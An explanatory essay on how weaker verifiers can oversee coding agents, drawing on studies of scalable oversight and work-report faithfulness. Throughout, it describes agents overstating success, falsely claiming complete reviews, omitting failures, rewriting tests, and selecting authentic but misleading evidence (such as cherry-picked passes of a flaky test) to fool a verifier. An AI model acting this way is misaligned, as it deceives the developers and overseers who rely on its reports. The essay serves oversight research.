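# When can evidence supplied by an AI agent be enough for a weaker verifier to oversee it?

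## What does it mean for an agent's evidence to be enough?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a less capable overseer, whether a person or a weaker AI model, can supervise a more capable AI system. It is needed when the overseer cannot do the work, repeat it, or follow it step by step. The overseer then has only the material the system supplies with its result, such as a report, a set of records, an argument, or sometimes a proof, and must decide from it whether to accept the system's claims.

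Coding agents have made this situation common. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and revises its own work over many steps with little supervision. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and come back to a report, which becomes their main account of what changed. In the paper's sample, 37.24% of reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

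An agent does some work, makes a claim about it and supplies evidence, and a less capable verifier accepts or rejects the claim. Complexity theorists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s as the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply it to a person who questions a large language model. On their account, the verifier need not know how the model reached its answer if it can check the answer's consequences or the argument that supports it. The claim may therefore be checkable even if the model's explanation of its own reasoning is inaccurate.

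### Three ways to be stronger

An agent may have more knowledge, computing power or skill than its verifier, and evidence that makes up for one of these gaps may not help with another.

An agent may know more than its verifier. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models an agent that has inspected a situation its supervisor cannot directly assess, and so has private knowledge of how good its proposed action is. In an experiment by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges answered questions about short stories they had not read. The debaters had the full text and could reveal short quotations, which the interface marked as verbatim. Michael and colleagues point out that an unlimited exchange could reveal the entire story, which would remove the gap. The remedy for this kind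 of gap is disclosure, and the verifier needs the disclosed records to be authentic, with nothing important missing.

Disclosure helps much less when the agent's advantage is computing power, because the verifier knows the procedure but lacks the resources to run it. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding which laws a company has violated from hundreds of pages of records. A human expert could read everything, but that would be unreasonably expensive, so handing the expert every page doesn't solve the problem. The verifier needs a check that takes much less work than the task itself. Factoring is the textbook example, since finding the two large primes whose product is a given number can take enormous effort, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes almost none.

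An agent's greater skill is harder for a verifier to overcome. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on proofs by a single agent, assumes that the verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to perform it. It leaves open the case in which the verifier has no such description because people do not know how to do the task at all. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to studying a skill gap. It used questions in mathematics, coding and logic for which the judge and agent saw the same material but differed in ability, so more records would not have helped the judge. A less skilled verifier needs an argument broken into steps it can assess, or a critic as skilled as the agent who can point out the flaw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester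 and colleagues, 2026) lists persuasion among the capabilities in which a model may surpass its judge. An agent can use the skill that helps it explain a true argument to make a false one convincing.

### One code change, three claims

Suppose that a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent returns a changed version and reports that the change fixes the bug, breaks nothing else, and was made without cheating. The agent may have opened files that the developer hasn't and run more tests than the developer has time for, and it may know the programming library better.

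"This fixes the fault" is the easiest of these claims to support, because one demonstration can provide most of the evidence needed. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code shows that the change altered the faulty behaviour. OpenAI's description of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, calls these FAIL_TO_PASS tests. One demonstration can also disprove the claim. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a user reported missing database tables, and the agent added code and asserted that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new routine was discarding every block of database commands because each began with a comment. Even a successful restart would have left some doubt, because a test may capture only one example of what the user wanted, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair*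 (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cautions.

The claim that a patch (a proposed code change) breaks nothing else is about every behaviour of the program, and no finite set of tests covers them all. SWE-bench checks for breakage with PASS_TO_PASS tests, which pass before the patch and should still pass after it. Following the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, Nafis (2026) argues in *Decided or Open?* that a failed test can show that a patch is wrong, but no number of passed tests can show that it is right. Nafis therefore separates refuting evidence, such as a failed test, from confirming evidence, such as a proof that the patch is equivalent to a fix already known to be correct.

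In practice, patches that pass every test can still be wrong. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch for the web framework Django that passes every existing test because the tests check only the output of the function being repaired. The patch lacks a necessary change in downstream code that processes URLs. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early agent built on GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were incorrect but passed the tests. It also cites a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of all the patches analyzed and the second is a share of only those that passed.

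The claim "I did not cheat" is about the agent's conduct. Cheating here includes rewriting a test so that it passes, or adding code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Inspecting the program may expose some of this, but it cannot settle the claim, because an agent that copied a leaked solution and one that worked it out can deliver identical files. The evidence has to come from a complete record of what the agent did, since the claim covers every action and a gap in the log could hide cheating. Wu and colleagues recommend recording which tests and results were visible during the repair, and whether the test run was itself sound. They recount an audit of early repair systems in which one set-up, for PHP, allowed the patched interpreter to be used in checking its own test results.

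One of these claims can be true while another is false. A change may fix the fault but break something else, and an agent may cheat and still happen to produce a correct patch.

### Completeness, soundness and false acceptance

A good method of checking is both complete and sound. It is complete if an honest agent with a true claim can get it accepted. It is sound if, whatever the agent does, the verifier has a low probability of accepting a false claim, an error called false acceptance. A method needs both properties because a verifier could be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim, or perfectly complete by accepting every claim. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies both criteria to the tests that coding agents write for themselves, measuring how reliably those tests accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones.

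The phrase "whatever the agent does" matters most because it makes soundness a worst-case guarantee. A checker with a good average record may still have a blind spot, and an agent that finds it can exploit it every time.

The two properties also conflict when people do the checking. Zhang and colleagues allow for an honest model that answers a fair question badly and for a person who misreads a correct answer, so each additional check makes false acceptance less likely but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a false claim survives each check with probability at most 0.5, whatever happened in the earlier checks, while a true one survives with probability 0.98. After five checks, a false claim has at most about a 3% chance of acceptance and a true one about 90%. Ten checks lower the chance of false acceptance to at most about 0.1%, but they also reject nearly a fifth of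 true claims.

Whether a false acceptance or a false rejection is worse depends on how the verdict is used. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that when a verdict serves as a reward in training, false acceptance does more damage, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. For the developer, a false rejection means another round of work, while a false acceptance may put a broken program into service.

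### What a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why the worst case matters so much:

P(true | evidence) = P(evidence | true) × P(true) ÷ (P(evidence | true) × P(true) + P(evidence | false) × P(false))

Suppose the developer is initially 70% confident that the change is good, and the agent presents a clean test log for 95% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 such changes, 700 are good and 300 are bad. A clean log comes with 665 of the good changes and 15 of the bad ones, so seeing one raises the developer's confidence to 665/680, or about 98%.

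If the agent learns to produce a clean log in 60% of the false cases, perhaps by choosing which tests to run, then 180 of the 300 bad changes come with one, and the developer's belief should rise only to 665/845, about 0.79. The log looks the same as before, but it is weaker evidence because the agent now produces it more often when the claim is false, which the developer cannot observe directly. With a sound method, the developer doesn't need to guess how often this happens, because the method caps the chance of accepting a false claim for every strategy the agent might learn.

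Evidence that appears equally often in true and false cases leaves belief at 0.7. Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they let a single model choose which answer to argue for. The judge was equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, however the model answers. In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule by listing all the requirements in advance and checking one at random in each round. One failure is enough to reject the schedule, but each pass is weak evidence when the list is long. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser would need 299 passed checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, whereas going through the whole list would take only 100. Random checks work well when a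 false claim must be wrong in many places, but a faulty code change may break only one obscure function.

How much belief is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose accepting a true claim brings a benefit b, accepting a false one does harm c, and rejecting brings neither. Accepting then has a higher expected value than rejecting when the probability that the claim is true exceeds c/(b + c). If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9. The probability given the original log exceeds this threshold, but the probability given the log from the agent that has learned to pick its tests does not.

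### Who supplies the evidence and who may contest it

The main schemes for overseeing a stronger agent differ in where the evidence comes from and in who has the chance to attack it.

| Scheme | Who supplies the evidence | Who may contest it | The code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent, in its own words | The verifier, with whatever other information it has | "I fixed the fault and edited no tests" |
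| Curated evidence | The agent, from records of real actions that it selects or creates | The verifier, who can inspect the records on offer but not the missing ones | A log of a test that fails before the change and passes after it |
| Certificate | The agent, in a form that a cheap check can settle | Anyone who runs the check | A formal proof that all other behaviour is unchanged |
| Consultancy | One agent that argues for an answer | The judge, by asking questions | The agent defends its change to the developer |
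| Debate | Two agents, or a proposer and a critic | The opponent, in front of the judge | A second agent hunts for an input on which the change fails |

In consultancy and debate, the verifier is usually called the judge. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, and they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time to imitate an adviser who may be lying. Zhang and colleagues observe that an ordinary user reviewing one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. Debate adds a party with a reason to expose mistakes, but Guan and colleagues note that its classic theoretical guarantees assume that one of the two debaters is truthful.

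The schemes can also be combined. The quotations in the experiment by Michael and colleagues were curated evidence inside a debate, and a self-report can point to a certificate. If a certificate exists, the verifier hardly needs to trust the agent, because the check gives the same result whether or not the agent is honest. Most claims about a large program have no certificate, so the verifier has to ask harder questions about the agent's evidence.

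Whether an agent's evidence is enough depends on whether it is authentic, what it leaves out, whether the particular verifier can check it, and whether the verifier does. A mark showing that a quotation is verbatim establishes authenticity, as does a log that the agent could not edit. Authentic records can still mislead by selection. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even agents confined to accurate statements have some freedom over which ones to present, how to frame them and in what order. The verifier's ability also matters, since almost anyone can compare two entries in a schedule but many could not follow a long proof in one sitting. Elasky and colleagues distinguish a judge that treats a critic's statement as a claim to verify from one that treats it as testimony to summarise, and only the first benefits from evidence that it could have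 checked.

The remaining questions are whether the agent knows the answer and whether it gains by misleading. In the database case, the agent found the discarded commands only when it re-examined its routine after the user's challenge, so a sincere report before then could have been just as wrong. Michael and colleagues warn that if human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings will teach a model to sound truthful without being so. An agent trained this way has a reason to move from 5% of the false cases to 60%.

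## How reliable are agents' own accounts of their work?

The usual evidence for a code change is the agent's own report, which takes a minute to read but doesn't by itself show whether it is accurate. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) searched 20,574 logged sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something a coding agent had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes found, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. Developers caught most of the problems, and the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 2.99% of the episodes with a visible resolution.

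### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues studied agents' accounts of their work in SWE-chat, a dataset of coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, they began with 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They went back to the full transcripts and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then conceded or corrected it. They compared the resulting 395 claims with the agent's record of edits, commands and results, and could classify 339. They could not classify the other 56 because the agent had admitted a fault but the surviving records were not enough to establish the state of the work.

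| Category | Share of the 339 claims | What the agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 | The agent had added four tasks, which made ten |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix was already in a pull request (a change submitted for merging into a project) | The pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed |
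| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after 225 tests had passed | The agent had pushed the result to the wrong repository |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One audio component carried no sound data, which caused the silence | No observation had isolated that component as the cause |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories. In the cases that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent had usually done real work but overstated what it had achieved. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default never applied. Another agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real application. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would no longer hang, but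 it hung on the user's next attempt.

A claim that a code change fixes a fault can be wrong in the same way, when the agent tests only a part and reports on the whole. False statements about which actions the agent took were much rarer, at 13 of the 339 claims. This should not much reassure a developer who wants to know whether the agent cheated, because the sample contains only claims that a user noticed and challenged. Users may overlook a false account of how the agent produced a working patch more easily than a program that still hangs.

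The 37.24% figure comes from a separate random sample that did not depend on users' complaints. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 reports on actual work. One researcher compared the claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%, and two or more in 100 of those. Yang and colleagues do not offer this as a rate for coding agents in general, because the sessions came from early adopters working in public repositories. The rate could also be too low for the sample, because reports with doubtful claims that nobody could resolve stayed in the total without being counted as unfaithful.

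Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 conversation turns, and the agent spent an average of 12.71 minutes responding and running tools. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a minority of cases took much longer. These times exclude time users spent reading, thinking or testing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about software that still didn't work.

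### Going beyond the evidence without lying

A lie requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, and a session log does not record beliefs. Yang and colleagues therefore call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes further than the records support. In one session, an agent ran a code checker and filtered its output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent then reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. Even if there had been no error and the report had been true, it would still have been unfaithful, because the checker can print that line when it has found problems.

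People make this kind of mistake too, and the logs are often not enough to tell it apart from something worse. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of nearly half of the inaccurate self-reports they found.

Some false claims are harder to explain as hasty inference. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, each small enough to fit in the model's working memory. A file counted as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, yet agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, in 213 it did not mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. Even if every agent that touched all the files also claimed a complete review, more than half of such claims would have been false.

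An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has evidence in its own record that the claim is false. Smyth and colleagues still define overclaiming without reference to intent. They suggest that training may have rewarded work that looked complete without distinguishing it from work that was complete, but they did not test that explanation. They designed the tasks to be long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates don't apply to all agent work.

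The verifier ends up accepting a false claim whether the agent lied or guessed. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. A developer who relied on the false claim would have had no reason to look for the missed defects.

### Checking a report against the record

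In many of these cases, the agent's log contained the evidence against the claim. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to find such evidence automatically. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which receives the complete report and the relevant record of what happened before the agent wrote it, but not the user's later complaints or the agent's later admissions. The model picks out the claims it can check and compares each with the record, using the four categories as a guide to likely errors. It compares a reported test verdict with the test's output. If the agent reports a fix, the model checks whether the evidence concerns the right file and version and whether the work covers everything the agent claims. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the relevant evidence and its reasons.

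Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports, using the human annotations as the standard. It reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%. This score gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, so a detector can't score well by approving everything. The baseline, in which the same model received the same records and was asked once to find any unfaithful claims in the report, scored 80.42%.

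Most of the difference came from unfaithful claims that the baseline missed. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of all unfaithful claims, and the baseline caught 59.71%. For example, one agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this claim and the baseline did not. However, FaithDetector could be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

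The published rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful. Of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag, 3.3% were unfaithful, compared with 9.8% of those the baseline did not flag. These are average rates on reports by agents that had no reason to evade the detector, so they do not guarantee soundness.

These results also do not show that a weak verifier could detect unfaithful claims. The SWE-chat sessions date from January to April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra is newer than the agents that wrote the reports. A frontier model was therefore checking older systems, which reverses the usual problem of scalable oversight. Even this model missed two in five unfaithful claims when given only the short request. Yang and colleagues did not test a smaller model with the same guidance or separate the effect of the categories from that of the rest of the procedure.

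Checking many of the claims may not require a frontier model, because the researchers settled them by reading the records, which takes patience more than superior programming skill. The obstacle may then be the time needed to read a long log. An agent could shorten the work by attaching the log entries behind each claim, but it would also be choosing which entries the verifier sees.

Other research found language models less reliable as checkers. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five models could detect when agents falsely claimed success on customer-service and app-based tasks. On tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, no combination of model and instructions exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance. The models relied on signs such as confident closing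 language instead of checking what had changed.

Advani also found that simple statistical detectors, which weigh the words in a text, reached 0.83 on the same benchmark and 0.95 on the app-based one. These detectors are far less capable than the agents they monitor, so a weak checker can be useful. But they rely on wording that tends to accompany failure and cannot test the claim itself, so an agent that learned to write differently could probably get past them.

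### How often agents' own checks mislead them

An agent may sincerely report success because it tested its work and found nothing wrong. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such tests are in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They studied terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a command line, and ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark.

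Three language models read the log of each run to find when the agent first had a complete solution, whether it then checked that solution, and whether the check exposed an error. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result, so they could compare the agent's verdict with the test result for the same version of the work. In one run, an agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first complete version failed the official test. During the run, the agent compiled that version, saw an error message, repaired the faulty step and compiled the proof again without errors.

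Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases, but the checks exposed only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but when a check showed none, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time.

This gap exists partly because the tasks were difficult. Only 31.93% of first solutions were correct, so a passed check raised the chance of correctness from about 32% to 52%, and a failed one lowered it to about 7%. Apart from this low base rate, a failed check was also stronger evidence than a passed one. At the average rates, a wrong solution was more than six times as likely as a correct one to produce an error, while a correct solution was a little over twice as likely as a wrong one to pass.

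Greater skill did not make agents better at finding their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 detected 49.60% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.75%. GPT-5.5 was still more reliable when it judged its own solution correct. It was right 64.21% of the time, compared with 29.75% for Qwen3.5-9B, because more of its first solutions were correct (49.24% compared with 12.02%). GPT-5.5 may have detected a smaller share of its errors because a strong model's remaining errors are subtler, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

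Self-checking improved the work. Agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, and average success rose from 31.93% for first solutions to 57.34% for final ones. All ten models ran in the same simple software set-up, so agents in other set-ups may check more or less often. The annotations are also imperfect, since the three language models that produced them matched human labels on 77% to 87% of a small calibration set. An agent's report that "I tested it and found no problems" can accurately describe what the agent did and still be weak evidence that the code is correct.

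### Why an admission may deserve more trust

Agents' final reports show a similar difference between good news and bad. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other AI agents. For two kinds of task, creating an agent from scratch and optimising an existing one, they checked the final reports against the logs, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agent had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it, not merely because the delivered program later failed on hidden test cases.

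Among the 61 reports, the records contradicted nine of the 40 that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that the final version of its program produced the required output for both practice cases, but it had never run that version. Qwen3.6 reported that its research agent was validated and that every citation led to a source, although the judge had told it one round earlier that there were no matching citations.

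An agent rewarded for finished work can gain by falsely claiming success, but it usually loses reward by admitting failure, so it has little reason to confess to a failure that did not happen. Because an admission of failure would rarely appear if it were false, it is strong evidence under Bayes' rule. Common-law courts use similar reasoning when they accept some second-hand statements because those statements went against the speaker's interest.

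The sample of 21 admissions supports only a small part of this argument. If the nine contradictions had been distributed at random among the 61 reports, the chance that all nine would involve claims of completion is only about 1.6%. That is fair evidence that admissions are contradicted less often than claims of completion, though the same few models wrote all the reports, so the reports are not fully independent. It is much weaker evidence that admissions are nearly always true. Even if one admission in ten were false, there would be an 11% chance of finding no false admissions in a sample of 21.

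The tasks were also so hard that admissions of failure were likely to be true. Nineteen of the 21 admissions came from tasks in which the coding agent had to build another agent from scratch. Across all 50 attempts at those tasks, the average score on hidden cases was 11.2 out of 100, and 20 attempts scored zero. An agent that admitted failure every time, without looking at its work, would rarely have been wrong. A better test would include many tasks that agents complete, to see whether they ever wrongly report failure.

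Agents can also report failures that did not happen. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks on which its delivered version had become worse. Wang and colleagues classified each report as a whole, and because the agent claimed overall completion in this one, they did not count its false statement about failure among the admissions.

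An admission is weaker evidence when the agent loses nothing by making it. An agent might overstate a difficulty so it can stop early, or admit a small fault and leave out a serious one. Developers can also train models to report their own misconduct, which changes what a model gains by confessing. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims would encourage omission, and they propose that evaluations also include a report that hedges too much. A report that hedges every claim contains few false ones, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to check.

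A developer can usually act on an agent's admission that its work is incomplete. If the agent writes that it could not run the tests for one part of the program, the developer knows where to look, and a mistaken warning leads only to an unnecessary check. The developer learns much less when there is no admission, since agents did not mention the gap in 27.5% of the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues recorded.

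## Can an agent gather the proof of its own work?

An agent that has just finished a task is well placed to prove it. It can identify which of its actions mattered, and it still has access to the software it changed, which the operators may shut down before anyone reviews the work. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained agents to carry out tasks on an Android phone and then select a few records as evidence. The verifier sees only those records and a closing message.

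Cai and colleagues wanted to replace two common ways of checking such tasks. One is a hand-written script that inspects the phone's final state, but someone has to write a new script for each kind of task. The other is a language model that reads the whole log. This costs more, and they argue that it also makes mistakes more likely, because much of a long log is irrelevant to whether the task succeeded.

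### How SmartSnap works

Suppose the task is to enter an expense in a budgeting app. Each time the agent taps or types, the software around it records the action and the screen that followed, and gives the pair a number. Cai and colleagues call such a pair an exhibit. When the agent believes it has finished, it reviews the log and submits the numbers of one to three exhibits, and a program copies those exhibits into the verifier's input. The agent selects the records but does not write them, so it cannot submit one that shows $50 when the screen showed $5.

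They rejected two simpler kinds of evidence. A written summary is untrustworthy because the agent has an incentive to leave out its failures. A screenshot of the final screen can be uninformative, since an agent might fill in a table correctly and then return to the home page. Checking some tasks also requires comparing the screen before and after an action.

The agent's instructions set out three principles for choosing exhibits. "Completeness" means including every record needed to prove success. This is narrower than the completeness of a checking method, but it serves the same end, because a verifier may reject correct work if the proof has a gap. "Conciseness" means leaving out everything else. Cai and colleagues expect a shorter file to reduce false acceptance, because it gives the verifier fewer irrelevant details to misread. "Creativity" lets the agent take extra actions just to produce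 better proof. For example, the last click needed to install a browser extension only closes a dialog box, which does not show that the extension loaded. A creative agent then checks the toolbar for the extension's icon and submits that record.

The verifier in the experiments was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its instructions tell it to return a verdict of failure at once if the agent admits failure in its message. If the agent claims success, the verifier must find proof of every requirement in the exhibits and cite an exhibit for each factual statement it makes. It must assume that anything not shown in the exhibits did not happen. DeepSeek-R1 judged each submission three times, and the agent succeeded if at least two verdicts were favourable.

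These verdicts became rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. An agent earned 0.2 for submitting relevant evidence, even if that evidence proved the task had failed, and another 0.8 if the verifier accepted its claim. It lost 1.0 for output in the wrong format, and the design also includes a small penalty that grows with the number of exhibits. The agents made eight attempts at each task, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. The number of exhibits settled at about 1.5 per task during training.

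These rewards give an agent no reason to admit failure. An agent that knows it has failed can earn at most 0.2 by admitting it. If it falsely claims success and submits relevant evidence, it earns the same 0.2 when the verifier rejects the claim and 1.0 when the verifier accepts it. The agents' instructions also forbid them to give up or call a task impossible. Protection against false claims therefore depends on how strict the verifier is.

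### What the training achieved

Cai and colleagues trained four models on 726 tasks and tested them on 138 others from AndroidLab, a benchmark covering nine phone apps. They compared each model with an untrained version and with one fine-tuned to imitate ordinary demonstrations of the same 726 tasks, in which no agent gathered evidence.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with evidence gathering | Reinforcement learning added |
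|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 5.07% | 20.28% | 23.91% | 31.15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.32% | 20.28% | 30.15% | 30.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.14% | 19.56% | 26.81% | 36.23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.12% | 22.46% | 28.98% | 34.78% |

Qwen3-8B went from completing 14 of the 138 tasks to 50, matching the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1, which had no special training. Much of that gain would have come from any training on these tasks, since ordinary fine-tuning alone took the model to 27. Demonstrations that included evidence gathering took it to 37. Cai and colleagues attribute this difference to the need for proof, which they say teaches an agent to break a task into parts that it can confirm one at a time. That is plausible, but the new demonstrations also came from a different source (DeepSeek-V3.1 and another large model), so some of the improvement may reflect better examples.

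The effect of the last step, reinforcement learning, is harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B completed 13 more tasks after it, while Qwen2.5-7B barely improved. The comparison includes no agent that received reinforcement learning without gathering evidence, so practice on the tasks with any reasonably accurate reward might have helped as much.

The experiment also provides little information about whether a weaker verifier could rely on such evidence. DeepSeek-R1 was far more capable than the agents it judged, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Another model, GLM4, produced the success rates in the table by reading the agents' entire logs. These rates measure how often agents completed their tasks, but a developer would also need to know how often DeepSeek-R1 accepted false claims. The agents could have improved even if it did so regularly, as long as real successes earned more reward on average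 than failures.

### What a true but selective record can hide

For the developer with the faulty program, the claim "this fixes the fault" suits SmartSnap's method. The agent could submit the failing test run on the old code and the passing run on the new code. The records would have to identify the version of the code in each run and show that the test itself had not changed. The passing run would also have to come from the version the agent delivered, because a later edit could bring the fault back. If any of this evidence is missing, the verifier assumes that the step did not happen and rejects the claim, so the agent has good reason to supply it.

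The same rule works against the developer when the claim is that something did *not* happen, because a few exhibits chosen by the agent cannot rule out records showing that it did. Suppose the change breaks the program's export function and the agent sees the export test fail. If the agent leaves the failure out of its exhibits, a verifier that treats unseen events as not having happened will conclude that nothing broke. Similarly, an agent that claims "I did not cheat" can leave out the moment when it rewrote a test.

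Letting an agent create evidence adds another difficulty, because the agent can choose which results to submit. Suppose the fault is intermittent, so the test passes on one run in five even though the agent has fixed nothing. If the agent runs the test ten times, it has about an 89% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8¹⁰). It can then submit that pass as evidence, and the record will be authentic. The verifier would need to see all ten runs, or repeat the test itself, to judge how well the pass supports the claim that the fault is fixed.

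*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows how much the choice of records can matter. An agent had to write a fast routine that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and an eigenvector for it, a vector that the matrix only rescales. The agent tested its routine on 500 random matrices of each size and found no errors. A later test, with entries of very different magnitudes, failed on a two-by-two matrix. The agent delivered the unstable code anyway. Nobody had asked it to select evidence of its work, but if someone had, the 500 successful tests per size would have looked like strong evidence.

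The routine got a full score on the benchmark's own tests. The two correctness tests reset the random number generator in the same way, so they checked the same single matrix of each size. The speed test ran the routine on 100 more matrices of each size but did not check the answers.

### Letting the verifier choose what to check

Sun and colleagues found the fault using a system in which the verifier decides what counts as proof. A language model reads the task and a description of the starting conditions, then lists the requirements that any acceptable result must meet. It does not see the agent's work or its account of that work, so the agent cannot narrow the goal to something like "the provided tests pass". A second model tests the list by looking for a wrong result that would meet every requirement and a correct result that would fail one.

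Other models then propose a check for each requirement, run it, and review whether the check was adequate. Each requirement specifies whether the log of the agent's actions is enough evidence or whether the verifier must examine the delivered files and programs. An ordinary program combines the results into a verdict, which is "unverified" if only the log supports the final result.

In the eigenvector case, the verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one with two entries of about 10²³ and two smaller than 1. At that scale, the routine rounded a small but necessary number to zero, and the vector it returned failed the equation stated in the task. A standard library routine handled the same matrix correctly. The verifier saved the matrix, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

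Sun and colleagues tested the system more broadly on five recorded runs of each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. On 36 of the 89 tasks, some runs had succeeded and others had failed, and the verifier had to pick out a successful one. It did so on 30 of these tasks, compared with 24 for a baseline that used the same model but scored runs from their logs alone. Most of the baseline's scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences decided its choices. However, a task counted as solved if a successful run was among those tied for first place, which favours a method that leaves runs tied.

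The new system was also slow. An agent needed about three minutes and two cents to produce a run, but the verifier needed tens of minutes to check it, so an overseer who lacks computing power would gain little from this verifier.

A related system, Sauron, searches the records selectively to limit how much it has to read. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built it to grade agents against lists of specific criteria. An investigating model sends small queries to the agent's log and to the final state of the files and accounts. It must cite the exact location of each fact it relies on, and a separate checker compares the claim with what appears there. A program compares simple values, while claims that need interpretation go to a model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage. A criterion counts as met only if confirmed facts support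 it, and criteria still undecided when the budget runs out count as unmet.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a savings report, and the assistant replies that it has. Sauron finds a total of $1,147 for Amazon purchases in the saved report, but the account data the assistant retrieved, which appears in the log, gives $1,832.48. Finding the mistake requires both records.

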